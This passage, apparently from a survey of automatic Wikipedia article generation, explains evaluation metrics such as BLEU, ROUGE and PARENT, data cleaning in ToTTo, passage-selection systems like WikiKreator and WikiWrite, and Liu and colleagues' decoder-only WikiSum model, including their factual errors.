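| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" (false) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| "a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence first, and ROUGE ranks it second, ahead of the sentence that uses the most information from the infobox. Only PARENT ranks the three sentences sensibly.

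### Scoring against the record as well

PARENT compares a generated text with both the human text and the record. For each word sequence *g*, it estimates *w*(*g*), the probability that the record supports *g*. In the simplest version, *w*(*g*) is the share of words in *g* that occur somewhere in the record, so "painter" gets 1 and "farmer" gets 0.

Precision measures how much of the generated text is justified. A sequence earns full credit if it is in the human text, and otherwise earns *w*(*g*). For sequences of *n* words, with *m*(*g*) equal to 1 if the human text contains *g* and 0 if it does not,

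precisionₙ = Σ [*m*(*g*) + (1 − *m*(*g*)) *w*(*g*)] ÷ number of sequences in the generated text.

A correct fact from the record thus costs nothing, even if the human writer left it out.

Recall measures how much the generated text includes. It has two parts:

recall = (recall from the human text)^(1−λ) × (recall from the record)^λ

The first part weights each sequence in the human text by *w*(*g*), so that a system is not penalized for omitting "miller". The second part measures how much of each value in the record the text reproduces, averaged over all the values. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. PARENT averages precision and recall over sequences of one to four words, then combines them with the usual formula, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

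For the sentences about Clara Voss, PARENT removes most of the reward for invention. With λ at 0.6, the average for WikiBio, the faithful sentence scores 0.98 and the invented one 0.96. But Dhingra and colleagues also give a rule that sets λ for each record by how much of the record the human text covers. Here the human sentence covers everything, so the rule sets λ to 0, and the invented sentence scores higher, 0.96 to 0.95. The invented sentence still gets credit for "the daughter of a", which is in the human text, and is penalized only for "farmer".

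Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT on 16 systems. About 500 crowd workers made 8,800 choices between pairs of sentences, and the researchers calculated how closely each automatic score matched the workers' ranking of the systems. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They calculated correlations separately for four very different kinds of system and for 13 settings of a single network, then averaged the two results. PARENT averaged 0.84, BLEU 0.48 and ROUGE −0.03. ROUGE's correlation was 0.52 for the different kinds of system but −0.59 for the 13 settings, so a developer who used it for tuning would have tended to choose the worse settings.

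The workers were told to mark a sentence down for any information that wasn't in the infobox, even if it was true. PARENT is based on the same idea of quality, which partly explains its lead. Under these instructions, the workers even preferred the best networks' sentences to Wikipedia's own. PARENT's lead over BLEU was smaller on WebNLG, at 0.85 to 0.82. The texts in that dataset were written from the data, so their writers had little reason to add anything.

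Dropping the divergent sentences from the test set would not be enough to fix BLEU. When the researchers kept only WikiBio sentences that the infobox fully supported, BLEU ranked the 13 settings less accurately than before. Those sentences tend to contain few facts, and BLEU penalised systems for including more of the infobox than the human writer had.

PARENT is much less reliable for single sentences than for whole systems. When the researchers used it to pick the better of two sentences, its choice matched the workers' about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for random guessing.

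### Cleaning the human text

The other remedy is to remove the unsupported facts before training. For *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020), annotators removed them from English Wikipedia sentences that seemed to describe a table. The dataset leaves out infoboxes to avoid overlap with WikiBio.

One sentence said that the sprinter Gabriele Becker had won the German under-23 title over 100 metres before her selection for the 1995 World Championships. The table listed her results at international competitions but not the German title. The annotator highlighted the cells that supported the sentence, deleted the unsupported phrases, and replaced "she" with her name. After the grammar was corrected, the sentence read "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." Annotators deleted something from 85% of the sentences, which cut the average length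 from 27 words to 16. The finished training set has 120,761 examples. A system receives the table and the highlighted cells and has to write the sentence.

Networks trained on the cleaned data still invented facts. Human judges looked at 500 sentences from each of the two best networks and called a sentence faithful only if the table or one of the human-written versions supported everything in it. They rated 76% of the more faithful network's sentences as faithful, compared with 94% of the human-written ones. The network's errors included plausible words such as "first" and "winning" that the table didn't support, and wrong counts, such as eight races in a season that had six. These results show that divergence is only part of the explanation, but not how much the cleaning helped, because the experiment did not include a network trained on the original, uncleaned sentences.

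Cleaning also has a drawback for an encyclopedia, because a system trained on cleaned sentences learns to write only what is in the table. It would omit Becker's German title, which belongs in her article.

### Large language models and structured records

A large language model can write from a record when given an instruction and a few examples, without training on matched pairs. Priyanka and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-3 did much worse than networks trained for the task, and one from 2025 in which GPT-4o did much better with more detailed instructions.

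Their own comparison, published in October 2026, tests recent models, including GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemma 4, against T5, an older network that they trained on each dataset. The records were short, with at most seven facts in WebNLG, and the human texts almost never diverged from them. On one test set, T5 had a BLEU score of 58.6, Gemma 53.7 and GPT-5 mini 51.9. In earlier work, the gap had been tens of points. T5 also scored higher on PARENT. But when other language models judged the sentences against the records alone, they found fewer contradictions and omissions in the newer models' output than in T5's. This advantage grew with the size of the record. The researchers had turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down to its minimum, so the results may understate what such models can do.

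People then checked 220 of the sentences, two for each of 110 records. They found the trained network and the language model unfaithful about equally often, but in different ways. The trained network garbled facts or left them out, while the language model added details that the record didn't support. The model judges were good at finding omissions and contradictions but failed to detect the additions. Replacing BLEU with a model judge therefore leaves unsupported additions, the typical error of the newer systems, largely unmeasured.

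Human annotators can look for such additions directly. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three of the researchers marked every faulty passage in a text as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. They would mark a wrong birth year for Clara Voss as incorrect, and the statement that her father was a farmer as not checkable, even if it is true.

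## Choosing and arranging passages from the web

Infoboxes and Wikidata contain little of the information in an article about a disease or an actor's career. Sauper and Barzilay, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a program that instead copies passages from web pages and arranges them under headings learned from existing articles.

### A template learned from section headings

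The program first determines what an article in a given domain, such as diseases, should cover. It collects the section headings of the human-written articles and groups those with similar wording, such as "Causes" and "Genetic causes". It discards groups whose headings have too little in common. It then keeps the *k* largest groups, where *k* is the average number of sections in an article, and names each group after its most frequent heading. Finally, it puts these headings in the order that best matches the order of sections in the human-written articles.

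*k* was four in both domains that the researchers tried. The template for actors was biography, early life, career and personal life, and the one for diseases was diagnosis, causes, symptoms and treatment.

These templates describe a typical article less well than one might expect. In *Automated Creation of Wikipedia Articles*, a thesis on an earlier version of the system, Sauper (2009) counted how many articles had each section. "Career" was the most common actor heading, but only 723 of 2,150 articles had it, and 201 had "Biography". Of 523 disease articles, 221 had "Symptoms" and 54 had "Diagnosis". The actor headings also overlap, since a biography normally includes a person's early life and career.

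To find text for a new article, the program searches the web for the title together with each heading, for example "3-M syndrome" and "diagnosis". Sauper also tried queries made of words typical of a section's text, but they worked less well. For "Personal life", the best such query was "marriage children relationship". For the actress Emma Watson, who was young and unmarried at the time, it returned pages about parenting and divorce.

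The program takes the first ten results for each heading and splits the pages into paragraphs. It gets about six passages from a page, or around 60 candidates for each heading.

### Scoring the passages and choosing a set

The program describes each passage *e* by a list of numbers, φ(*e*). They include how often each word and pair of words occurs, and the numbers of dates, names, pronouns, exclamation marks and mentions of the title. Another number records how many other candidates for the same topic resemble the passage, because the researchers took repetition as a sign that a passage was accurate and relevant. Each topic *j* has its own list of weights, **w**ⱼ, and a passage's score is

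scoreⱼ(*e*) = φ(*e*) · **w**ⱼ

The program calculates each candidate's score by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. It then ranks the candidates for each topic from highest to lowest score.

If the program simply took the top passage for every topic, the article might repeat itself. For a child star, the best passages for "Early life" and "Career" may both describe the same first film. The program therefore chooses all the passages together by integer linear programming, a method of finding the whole numbers that make a sum as small as possible while obeying fixed constraints. Let *x*ⱼₗ be 1 if the article uses the passage ranked *l* for topic *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimises the total of the ranks,

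Σⱼ Σₗ *l* · *x*ⱼₗ

subject to two constraints:

- Exclusivity: Σₗ *x*ⱼₗ = 1 for every topic *j*. Each topic gets exactly one passage.
- Redundancy: (*x*ⱼₗ + *x*ⱼ′ₗ′) · sim(*e*ⱼₗ, *e*ⱼ′ₗ′) ≤ 1 for every two passages from different topics. Here sim is cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. If two passages have a similarity above 0.5, using both would make the left side greater than 1, so the program can use only one of them.

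Suppose topic A is the child star's early life, with passages a1 and a2 in order of rank, and topic B is her career, with b1 and b2. The similarity is 0.7 between a1 and b1, 0.6 between a2 and b1, and 0.2 for the other pairs.

| Passages | Total of ranks | 2 × similarity | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and b1 | 2 | 1.4 | no |
| a2 and b1 | 3 | 1.2 | no |
| a1 and b2 | 3 | 0.4 | yes |
| a2 and b2 | 4 | 0.4 | yes |

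The program picks a1 and b2, whose ranks add up to 3, the lowest total allowed. If a2 and b1 had been less alike, that pair would also have been allowed, with the same total. The two pairs would then have tied, even if b1 had scored far higher than b2, because the objective counts only ranks.

The weights come from training on existing articles, and they all start at zero. For each article, the program adds the real Wikipedia section *s* to the candidates for its topic, ranks them and runs the whole selection. If the passage it chooses, *x*, has a similarity below 0.8 to the real section, it changes the weights for that topic:

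**w**ⱼ ← **w**ⱼ + φ(*s*) − φ(*x*)

For example, suppose the real section contains three dates and no exclamation marks, but the program chose a passage from a fan site with one date and two exclamation marks. The weight for dates then rises by 2 and the weight for exclamation marks falls by 2, so that passage will rank lower next time. The program goes through the articles repeatedly until the weights settle or it reaches a set number of rounds.

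### What joint selection added

Sauper and Barzilay trained the system on 90% of the 2,150 actor articles and 523 disease articles, and tested it on the rest. They excluded Wikipedia from the search results and scored the output with ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a text shares with the human-written article. Recall is the share of the human article's words that appear in the generated text, and precision is the share of the generated words that appear in the human article. F combines the two.

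They compared the full model with three simpler systems. "Search" copied the opening paragraphs of the top search result. "No template" chose passages that looked typical of the domain, whatever their topic. "Disjoint" used the template but chose the best passage for each topic separately. They also built an "oracle" that used the human-written article to pick the candidate passage most similar to each of its sections.

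| System | Actors: recall | Actors: precision | Actors: F | Diseases: recall | Diseases: precision | Diseases: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| No template | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Disjoint | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Full model | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Oracle | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

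Joint selection raised the F-score from 0.36 to 0.41 for actors, almost entirely through better precision, and from 0.35 to 0.37 for diseases. The Disjoint system left out the linear program during both training and writing, so the comparison doesn't show whether joint training produced better weights or whether removing repeated passages at the end was enough to produce the gain.

The researchers also concluded from the scores that the template was important. That holds for diseases, where both systems with a template clearly beat the one without. But for actors, the system without a template beat Disjoint, which uses one, by 0.39 to 0.36, and scored only slightly below the full model.

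Even the oracle scored only 0.54 and 0.44. Better ranking of the passages could therefore have closed only part of the gap to the human articles, because the web pages often lacked the right material or worded it differently. However, the oracle isn't a strict upper limit for the full model, because the oracle could add sections that were not in the template. Its disease articles had 5.8 passages on average, compared with four for the full model.

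Sauper's thesis shows that ROUGE scores can rank systems differently from human raters. Eight people rated the content of 16 actor articles from 1 to 5, giving the earlier version of the system an average of 3.40 and the oracle 4.25. Their ROUGE scores were in the opposite order, at 0.42 for the earlier version and 0.40 for the oracle. The oracle skipped any template section missing from the human article, so its articles were shorter and had lower recall. Sauper concluded that the human and automatic evaluations agreed, but they agreed only on the comparison with the simpler systems.

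### Passages out of context

The thesis prints ten generated disease articles in full. Many paragraphs are relevant and readable, but others are on the wrong subject. The "Causes" section for ablepharon macrostomia syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, explains the Greek origin of the word "syndrome". The "Symptoms" section for brittle nails recommends lotion and a vitamin. The "Treatment" section for macular hole, a tear in the retina, describes drug trials for macular degeneration and diabetes, although the article's first section says macular degeneration is a different condition.

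Some of these errors occur because the program can't leave a section out. It has to use one of its candidate passages under every heading, even if none of them is suitable.

Other passages are on the right subject but don't belong in an encyclopedia. The treatment section of the macular hole article refers to drugs that "we are currently investigating", because the paragraph came from an eye hospital's website. The symptoms section opens with "However", which refers to a sentence that the program didn't copy. Three of the ten articles contain nearly the same explanation of how parents pass on recessive disorders. It is correct, but it would fit hundreds of diseases, so readers learn little about any of them.

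Sauper also wrote that Wikipedia's copyright policy ruled out contributing the articles unchanged, and that people would first have to paraphrase them sentence by sentence. She and Barzilay did post some of them, though. Later researchers tried to automate the paraphrasing.

### WikiKreator: joining sentences

*WikiKreator* (Banerjee and Mitra, 2015) describes a system for expanding stubs, Wikipedia articles too short to cover their subject. The system still learns its headings from a Wikipedia category, using the ten most frequent, but its search and writing methods are different.

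WikiKreator runs one search for the whole article, using the title and key phrases from the stub's first sentence. A classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups, then assigns each passage to a heading based on the mix of words in the passage, and discards the passage if its confidence is below 50%. A section can therefore draw on several pages, whereas Sauper and Barzilay's program used a single passage for each section.

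To write the section, the program joins parts of different sentences. It turns the sentences into a graph in which each word is a point and arrows lead to the next word. If two sentences contain the same word as the same part of speech, they share a point, and the program can follow one sentence up to that word and continue along the other. Take these two sentences about the invented lighthouse at Corran Point:

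- "James Orr designed the lighthouse at Corran Point in 1871."
- "Visitors can climb the lighthouse, which closed in 1998."

One path through the graph gives "James Orr designed the lighthouse, which closed in 1998." This new sentence is true if both sources describe the same lighthouse, but the program could also produce it if the second sentence came from a page about another lighthouse, in which case it would be false.

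WikiKreator discards paths that have fewer than eight words, lack a verb or are too similar to a source sentence. None of these filters would catch the error. A linear program then chooses up to five sentences for the section. It favours those that contain important words, resemble the search query and read like ordinary English, and it avoids pairs with nearly the same meaning.

Banerjee and Mitra regenerated 500 existing articles in each of three categories and measured ROUGE-1 recall. They also tested an extractive version that copied five sentences from the same passages.

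| Category | Sauper and Barzilay's system | Extractive version | WikiKreator |
|---|---|---|---|
| American mathematicians | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Diseases | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| US software companies | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The extractive version scored higher than the older system, which suggests that drawing on several passages helped. WikiKreator scored higher still, which suggests that joining sentences let it fit in more of the relevant words. But irrelevant text doesn't lower recall, and false sentences can raise it, as they can BLEU, if they share words with the human article.

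### WikiWrite: similar articles, ordering and paraphrase

Banerjee and Mitra's *WikiWrite* (2016) addressed subjects that had no Wikipedia article. Such subjects have no categories yet, and even existing articles may belong to uninformative ones, such as "Living people". WikiWrite instead finds similar articles and learns its headings from them.

It does this with a neural network trained on 4.8 million Wikipedia articles, which gives each name and each article a list of 100 numbers based on the words that appear around it. Sonia Bianchetti, for instance, had no article, but 28 articles mentioned her near words such as "referee" and "International Skating Union". The articles with numbers closest to hers were about other skating officials and skaters, so the program could use them as models for her article. To find sources, it searches for the subject's name and the two most frequent nouns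 in the opening sentences of the 20 most similar articles.

WikiWrite joins sentences much as WikiKreator does, but requires the sentences to share two consecutive words. This requirement makes the grammar more reliable, but it wouldn't prevent the lighthouse error, because both sentences contain "the lighthouse".

The program also chooses the sentences and their order together. Its objective is to maximise

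Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ + λ Σᵢ,ⱼ cohᵢⱼ · arcᵢⱼ

where *p*ᵢ is 1 if the section includes sentence *i*, and *w*ᵢ measures how relevant and well formed that sentence is. The variable arcᵢⱼ is 1 if sentence *j* comes directly after sentence *i*, and cohᵢⱼ measures how well the two follow each other. The number λ, which the researchers set to 10, determines how much the order matters.

To calculate cohᵢⱼ, the program counts how often sentences with a given noun or verb are followed by sentences with another in the similar articles. If sentences with "born" often come before sentences with "studied", it tends to put a person's birth before their education. The program multiplies the probabilities for all the word pairs between the two sentences. This also favours sentences with few nouns and verbs, because each extra probability can only make the product smaller.

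The last step is paraphrasing, which the researchers added after Wikipedia editors found copied wording in WikiKreator's text. The program looks up alternative words and phrases in a database and picks those that are close in meaning and read naturally. In Banerjee and Mitra's example, "significant economic benefits for both countries" becomes "major financial advantages for the two countries". The sentence structure stays the same, but the meaning shifts slightly, because an economic benefit such as lower unemployment needn't be a financial one.

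For the offline tests, the researchers used 1,000 existing articles that at least 20 others mentioned. When they gave each system the text of a section and asked for its heading, WikiWrite had an F score of 0.62 and WikiKreator 0.48. They then regenerated the articles and measured ROUGE-1 recall on the first 200 words of each section:

| System | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|
| Sauper and Barzilay's system | 0.34 |
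| WikiKreator | 0.37 |
| WikiWrite | 0.44 |
| WikiWrite, using the human article's own references | 0.52 |

This comparison put the older systems at a disadvantage. They were designed to learn separate headings for each category, but Banerjee and Mitra trained them on all categories together and gave them the ten most frequent headings overall. The last row is more informative because only the sources changed. Using the pages that human editors had cited raised recall by 0.08, slightly more than WikiWrite's lead over WikiKreator. In this test, finding good sources thus mattered at least as much as the improvements in writing. None of the offline tests checked whether the generated sentences were true.

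### Subjects that don't fit the template

Sauper and Barzilay acknowledged that articles on actors and diseases are fairly consistent and that their method might not suit more varied categories. In WikiKreator's data, articles on mathematicians were less consistent than those on diseases. The roughly 7,000 disease articles contained 9,098 sections with one of the ten most frequent headings, but the roughly 2,100 articles on mathematicians had only 1,493. The ten headings for mathematicians included both "Awards" and "Awards and honors", which the classifier often confused. The ten for diseases included "Early life", probably because the category led to articles about people. WikiKreator also sometimes chose a heading that was too general. It put text about how people catch Middle East respiratory syndrome from camels under "Causes", while Wikipedia had it under "Transmission".

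Such variation is normal on Wikipedia. Piccardi, Catasta and colleagues found that 80% of section titles in English Wikipedia occur in only one article (*Structuring Wikipedia Articles with Section Recommendations*, 2018). Some of these titles are just unusually specific, such as "Monuments, images and cost" for a section that could be called "Monuments".

Piccardi and colleagues built a tool that suggests section headings to human editors, and their results favour the category labels that WikiWrite dropped. One version took its suggestions from articles with similar vocabulary. It proposed "Student life" for Stanford, California, because the town's article shares so many words with the university's. Its top suggestion matched a real heading in 20% of cases. For a version that counted headings within the article's categories, the figure was 57%, although the researchers first had to remove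 categories that mixed people, places and events. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since WikiWrite measured similarity differently and was tested on sorting text, not on choosing which sections to include.

A category template can also leave out the most important fact about someone. Pochampally, Karlapalem and Yarrabelly (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Automatic Generation of Wikipedia Articles for Named Entities*, point out that a template of early life, career, filmography and awards has no place for the death of the Indian actor Uday Kiran. Their program keeps the common headings, groups the leftover sentences by topic, and makes extra headings from those groups.

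They also found that a classifier could learn what belongs under some headings but not others. The classifier had an F score of 0.93 for sentences from "Career" sections and 0.12 for "Filmography", where the text is mainly a list of titles. For such headings, their program copies the matching section of a chosen website. On 130 subjects, the combined method had a ROUGE-1 F score of 0.42, compared with 0.39 when the classifier handled every heading and 0.22 when the program copied every section directly. The program still repeated itself. For example, the career section of a sample article on the actress Kim Sharma describes twice how a producer noticed her and cast her in her first film, once from each of two websites.

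Language models have made templates more flexible. *RAPID* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of outlines from about 2.6 million Wikipedia articles. For a new subject, it retrieves the outlines of articles on similar subjects and gives them to a language model as examples. The model drafts an outline, then adds or deletes sections after seeing the titles of pages found by a web search.

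A flexible outline can still fail to match the evidence. Yu and colleagues describe an outline with a "Controversies" section, although the search found nothing about any controversy, and no section for a document on media coverage. Sauper and Barzilay's program would have filled the empty section with an irrelevant paragraph, which a reader could at least recognise as out of place, whereas a language model may invent a controversy.

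## Training a neural network to summarise an article's sources

Programs that copy or join web passages need separate components to judge relevance, assign headings and order sentences. Liu and colleagues, at Google Brain, trained one neural network to do most of this. They treated a Wikipedia article as a summary of its source documents, so every existing article could be a training example.

### WikiSum

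The WikiSum dataset pairs each Wikipedia article's title and source documents with its lead section. The source documents are the pages the article cites, plus the first ten Google results for each of its section headings. The researchers removed Wikipedia pages from the results, along with pages that copied the article. They kept only articles with at least one cited page that they could download. This left about 2.3 million examples: 1,865,750 for training and about 233,000 each for tuning and testing.

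The search therefore relied on human editors, who had chosen the cited pages and written the headings that became search queries. A program writing about a new subject has no such pages or headings to use.

The median article had only two cited documents, totalling about 2,300 words. Only 59% of the words in the leads also occur in the source documents, compared with 76% and 79% in two datasets of news summaries. The researchers concluded that copying words from the sources would work less well for Wikipedia than for news. Some of the missing words are probably paraphrases, but others may state facts that the documents don't contain. Training on such examples teaches a network to add facts that its sources don't contain, as training on incomplete infoboxes does.

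### Ranking the paragraphs

The source documents are far too long for the network, so a simpler program first ranks their paragraphs. It uses tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula from search engines that gives rare words more weight. A paragraph's score is a sum over the words *w* in the title,

Σ_w *N*_w · log(*N*_d / *N*_dw)

where *N*_w is the number of times *w* occurs in the paragraph, *N*_d is the total number of paragraphs, and *N*_dw is the number of paragraphs that contain *w*.

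Suppose there are 1,000 paragraphs for the title "Corran Point lighthouse". "Corran" occurs in 10 of them, "Point" in 100 and "lighthouse" in 200. With base-10 logarithms, each occurrence is worth 2, 1 and 0.7 points respectively. A paragraph with "Corran Point" twice and "lighthouse" once scores 6.7, and a paragraph on the general history of lighthouses that uses the word six times scores 4.2. But a paragraph that reads "It went dark for the last time in March 1998" scores 0 because it contains no word from the title, even though it gives the closing date.

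The program puts the title first, adds the paragraphs from the highest score to the lowest, and cuts the text off after a fixed number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

### Writing with only a decoder

The network that writes the lead is a Transformer, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for translation. Its main operation is attention, which lets each token draw on others. For every token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. With all the lists stacked into tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d*ₖ numbers in each key,

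Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

A standard Transformer has two parts. The encoder processes each token of the source text and can use the tokens before and after it. The decoder then generates the output one token at a time, using the encoder's results and the tokens it has already generated.

Liu and colleagues dropped the encoder. They joined the source tokens *m* and the lead's tokens *y* into one sequence, with a separator δ between them,

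*w* = (*m*¹, …, *m*ⁿ, δ, *y*¹, …, *y*^η)

and trained the decoder to predict each token from the ones before it. To produce a new lead, the program supplies the source text and the separator, and the network continues from there.

The researchers expected removing the encoder to help, partly because it nearly halves the number of values that training has to adjust. The network also learns from predicting the source text, whereas an encoder-decoder learns only from its errors in the lead. And because the sources and the lead are in the same language, the researchers suspected that an encoder and a decoder learn many of the same things. In their experiments, the encoder-decoder did best with 500 to 1,000 source tokens and could not learn at all with 2,000. The decoder alone kept improving up to 4,000, at which point the graphics processors ran out of memory.

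Attention uses so much memory because the network compares every query with every key. With 11,000 tokens, that makes up to 121 million comparisons. The researchers reduced the number in two ways:

- Local attention divides the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and each token draws only on its own block. This takes about 2.8 million comparisons.
- Memory-compressed attention merges every three neighbouring keys into one, and does the same with the values. This takes about 40 million comparisons and still covers the whole text.

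The final network has five layers that alternate between local and compressed attention. The compressed layers can connect a name at the start of the text with a date thousands of tokens later, which local attention alone could not do. With these changes, the researchers could train on 11,000 tokens. They also tried a "mixture of experts", a layer with up to 256 small networks that sends each token to only a few of them. This lets a model store more information without using all of it at every step.

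### What raised the scores

The researchers scored the leads with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. They also measured log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the human-written text better.

| Model | Source tokens | Log-perplexity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 500 | 5.05 | 12.7 |
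| Transformer encoder-decoder | 500 | 2.47 | 34.2 |
| Decoder only | 4,000 | 2.22 | 33.6 |
| Decoder with compressed attention | 11,000 | 2.05 | 36.2 |
| The same with 128 experts | 11,000 | 1.93 | 37.9 |
| The same with 256 experts | 7,500 | 1.90 | 38.8 |

The recurrent network is an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. It scored 12.7, but the design could probably do better, because the researchers used a very small version with two layers of 128 units.

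The scores are also weak evidence that removing the encoder helps by itself. The plain decoder predicted the human text better than the encoder-decoder but had a slightly lower ROUGE-L. The models that did better also had compressed attention, and the best two had extra capacity as well. Liu and Lapata (2019; a different Liu) later tested both designs on WikiSum in *Hierarchical Transformers for Multi-Document Summarization*. Their encoder-decoder had a ROUGE-L of 34.7 with 800 source tokens, and the decoder with compressed attention had 34.9 with 3,000.

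Choosing better paragraphs made a much larger difference. To find out how much, Liu and colleagues built an extractor that cheated by looking at the answer. It ranked paragraphs by how many of the human-written text's word pairs they contained. The researchers then trained the encoder-decoder on 500 tokens chosen in different ways:

| Source documents | Ranking | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Cited pages and search results | Overlap with the human text | 59.3 |
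| Cited pages and search results | tf-idf | 34.2 |
| Cited pages only | tf-idf | 22.6 |
| Search results only | tf-idf | 2.8 |
| Cited pages and search results | None | 4.0 |

Letting the extractor see the human-written article added 25 points, while all the improvements to the Transformer added fewer than five, so the main bottleneck was the choice of material. But the 25 points overstate what could be gained by a ranking method that doesn't see the article. The cheating extractor favoured paragraphs that used the human editor's own wording, and any copies of the article that had escaped the filter would have ranked near the top. The score for search results alone is hard to explain. It is lower than the score without any ranking, yet adding search results to the cited pages raised ROUGE-L by almost 12 points.

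Liu and Lapata trained a ranker to predict how much a paragraph would overlap with the human-written lead, using only the paragraph and the title so that it would also work for new subjects. An encoder-decoder given 600 source tokens scored 30.7 without this ranker and 34.7 with it. Lengthening the input to 800 tokens added less than 0.1, and lengthening it further to 1,200 lowered the score.

They also built a network that processes each paragraph separately before exchanging information between paragraphs. Its ROUGE-L was at most about a point higher than those of the other two networks. The researchers then wrote 57 questions about 20 human-written leads and had people answer them from the generated leads. The scores differed much more, at 36% for the plain encoder-decoder, 43% for the decoder with compressed attention and 54% for the new network. Leads with similar ROUGE-L scores can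 therefore differ greatly in how much readers learn from them, although 20 leads is a small sample.

A comparison with Sauper and Barzilay's program is less informative, because Liu and colleagues scored leads, whereas the older figures are for whole articles, and the test articles were different. Liu and colleagues had a higher ROUGE-1 F-score for American actors (54 to 41) but a lower one for diseases (29 to 37). They suggested that the mixed result arose because their network had seen many more biographies than disease articles, while Sauper and Barzilay's program had a template for each category.

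### The same design in later language models

Most of today's large language models are Transformer decoders, which continue a text. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, also kept only the decoder, as *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) recounts, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the design used to generate language. The influence of the Wikipedia work is documented in summarisation research, where *Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer* (2019) credits Liu and colleagues with the decoder-only network it adapts.

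"Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences" introduced neither the Transformer nor the method of training a model to predict the next word. Its network learned only from WikiSum, whereas current models first learn from huge collections of general text.

The success of these models also does not prove that an encoder is a disadvantage. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* that developers switched to decoder-only models without a rigorous comparison. In their tests, with models of up to about 8 billion parameters, decoder-only models made better use of computing power in the first stage of training. After further training to follow instructions, encoder-decoders did as well or better on various tasks.

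### Fluency without a check on facts

Liu and colleagues also had people rate the writing. They took 25 examples from each of three systems, and three raters scored each example from 1 to 5 on five qualities. One of these was clear reference, which means that readers can tell whom or what the names and pronouns refer to.

| System | Focus | Grammar | Lack of repetition | Clear reference | Structure |
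|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Paragraphs copied by tf-idf | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Recurrent network | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

In a second test, raters saw the human-written text and chose between the outputs of two models. They preferred an encoder-decoder with a ROUGE-L of 34.2 to a model with 30.9 by 4.25 to 1. They preferred the best model, with 38.8, to that encoder-decoder by only 1.5 to 1, although the gap in ROUGE-L was larger. Each comparison had 25 examples and three raters. If the raters chose a model in all 75 ratings, the 1.5 to 1 result was 45 against 30, and chance alone would produce a margin at least that large about one time in ten.

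The five qualities did not include factual accuracy, so a well-written lead could get full marks even if it had the wrong dates. A year later, several of the same researchers measured accuracy in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text* (Goodrich, Rao and colleagues, 2019), which reports an inaccuracy rate of about 17% for the model. One lead gave the actor Peter Duryea, who was born in 1939, his father's birth year, 1907. The real rate of unsupported statements may have been higher, because the evaluators ignored any claim that the human-written lead neither confirmed nor contradicted.

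The network could also copy when it seemed to be summarising. Liu and colleagues called the best model's lead on the law firm Dewey & LeBoeuf a respectable alternative to Wikipedia's. It covers the merger that created the firm, its size and its collapse. But the source text contains nearly the same sentences in the same order, so an editor would have to reword the lead before publishing it. In one of its few changes, the network turned a mention of "an international law firm" formed in 2007 into the mistaken statement that Dewey *is* one, although the firm had gone bankrupt in 2012.

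### The first whole articles

The researchers then trained two models to write whole articles. One received up to 6,000 tokens of source text and wrote up to 2,192 tokens. The other received only the title and wrote up to 4,000 tokens. The published samples are about Wings Over Kansas, an aviation website that Carl Chance founded in 1998.

With source documents, the model wrote an article on the right subject, in three sections with sensible headings. But the article opens by calling the site "the best aviation history website I have encountered", a sentence that must come from a testimonial. It also copies the site's mission statement word for word and uses much of the same text in two sections. It omits the site's founder and founding date, and its promotional tone would break Wikipedia's neutrality rule.

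Given only the title "Wings Over Kansas", the model wrote about something different each time. One sample describes a best-selling album, another a 1965 event co-hosted by Mel Brooks, and a third a 2010 film whose plot summary soon turns into nonsense. The chart positions, sales figures and certification dates in the album article are all invented. The model had learned what an article about an album usually contains, but it had no source documents to take facts from.

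A network sometimes adds correct information that its sources lack. Liu and colleagues noticed that their models gave people's names in other scripts, such as Hindi for an Indian politician, and that these versions were often right even when Wikipedia's article didn't include them.

### Planning the topic of each sentence

These networks treat a lead as one long series of words. *Generating Summaries with Topic Templates and Structured Convolutional Decoders* (Perez-Beltrachini, Liu and Lapata, 2019) instead describes a network that plans each sentence before writing it. Its data, taken from WikiSum, included about 60,000 leads for each of three subjects (companies, films and animals), with the first 800 tokens of each lead's source text.

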